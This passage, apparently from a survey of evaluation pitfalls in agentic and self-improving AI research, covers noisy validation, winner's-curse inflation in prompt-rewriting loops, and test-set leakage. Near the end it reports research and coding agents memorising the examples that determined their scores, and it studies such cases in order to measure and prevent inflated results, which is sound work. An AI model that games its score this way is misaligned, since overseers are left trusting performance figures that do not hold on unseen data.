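The gains calculated from the table are 15.0 and 19.7 percentile points, but the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. To see how much overfitting contributed, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also chose the final submission by the score that had guided the search. If the agents had overfitted that score, this choice should have performed much worse than one based on unused data. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept improving throughout the run.

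They therefore blame evaluation noise, such as lucky splits, rather than memorisation of the data. They also saw faulty scores, including perfect validation results caused by bugs. Their experiment fixed the splits and stopped relying on self-reported scores at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each change. Choosing by test score still did about 4 points better than their method, but part of that difference is luck, because picking the best of many test scores also favours lucky submissions.

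*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers a similar explanation as an untested hypothesis. When an agent makes several independent attempts, it designs a new validation split in each one, so the scores are not comparable.

#### Very small validation sets

Selection can inflate scores a lot when the validation set is tiny. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model generated four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. They measured the real accuracy on another 600 questions that the loop never used.

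If four versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score is about one standard error too high on average. Going from 16 questions to 256 reduces the standard error by a factor of four. In the experiments, the final score exceeded the real accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Sometimes the scores rose when real accuracy barely changed or even fell. When the loop started from an instruction that already worked well, the measured gains in runs with 16 questions averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks. Real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other. GEPA, a widely used method for improving prompts, had the same problem on a task of sorting banking queries. With 16 validation questions, the measured gain was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

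Accepting only statistically significant improvements did not solve the problem. On a question-classification task, it reduced the real gain by 7.4 points for a small model and 12.3 for a larger one, because the significance test also rejected useful changes. Hu and Tang had more success with 64 extra questions that the loop never used for selection. Scoring the first and last instructions on those questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

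### Leaked test examples

Adaptive overfitting happens when people or agents learn about a test set from scores on it. Contamination is a different problem, where test examples get into the training data. Hiding the test set prevents contamination but not adaptive overfitting.

Bertran and colleagues gave research agents, called explorers, full access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy. The explorers learned to train on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducer agents given a 128-token note failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. This shows that a short note can't hold a leaked validation set, but it doesn't test whether the method would detect subtle overfitting by agents that see only validation scores.

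*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares two coding agents that worked on the same task in identical loops. One memorised the examples that determined its score, while the other chose general solutions even when they scored worse. The memorisation stopped when the instructions included a paragraph disclosing a separate held-out set.

Adding noise to the scores does not correct for contamination. Suppose a spam filter with a true accuracy of 90% has memorised 1,000 of the 10,000 holdout messages. Its expected holdout accuracy is 91% on the first submission. Gaussian noise makes the reported score less precise but leaves its average at 91%. Limiting feedback to one bit doesn't help either, because the filter didn't learn the labels from the leaderboard. The transfer theorem does not apply, since it assumes that the analyst learns about the sample only through the mechanism's answers.

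Leaked test data is a particular concern for agents built on language models, which may have seen public test sets during pretraining. Bertran and colleagues did not allow pretrained image models on ImageNet for this reason, and they suggest using datasets collected after the agent's training ended. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to limit the same problem. Fresh examples can expose scores inflated by either leaks or adaptive overfitting. A leak inflates scores from the first submission, while adaptive overfitting starts at zero and can grow with the number of queries.
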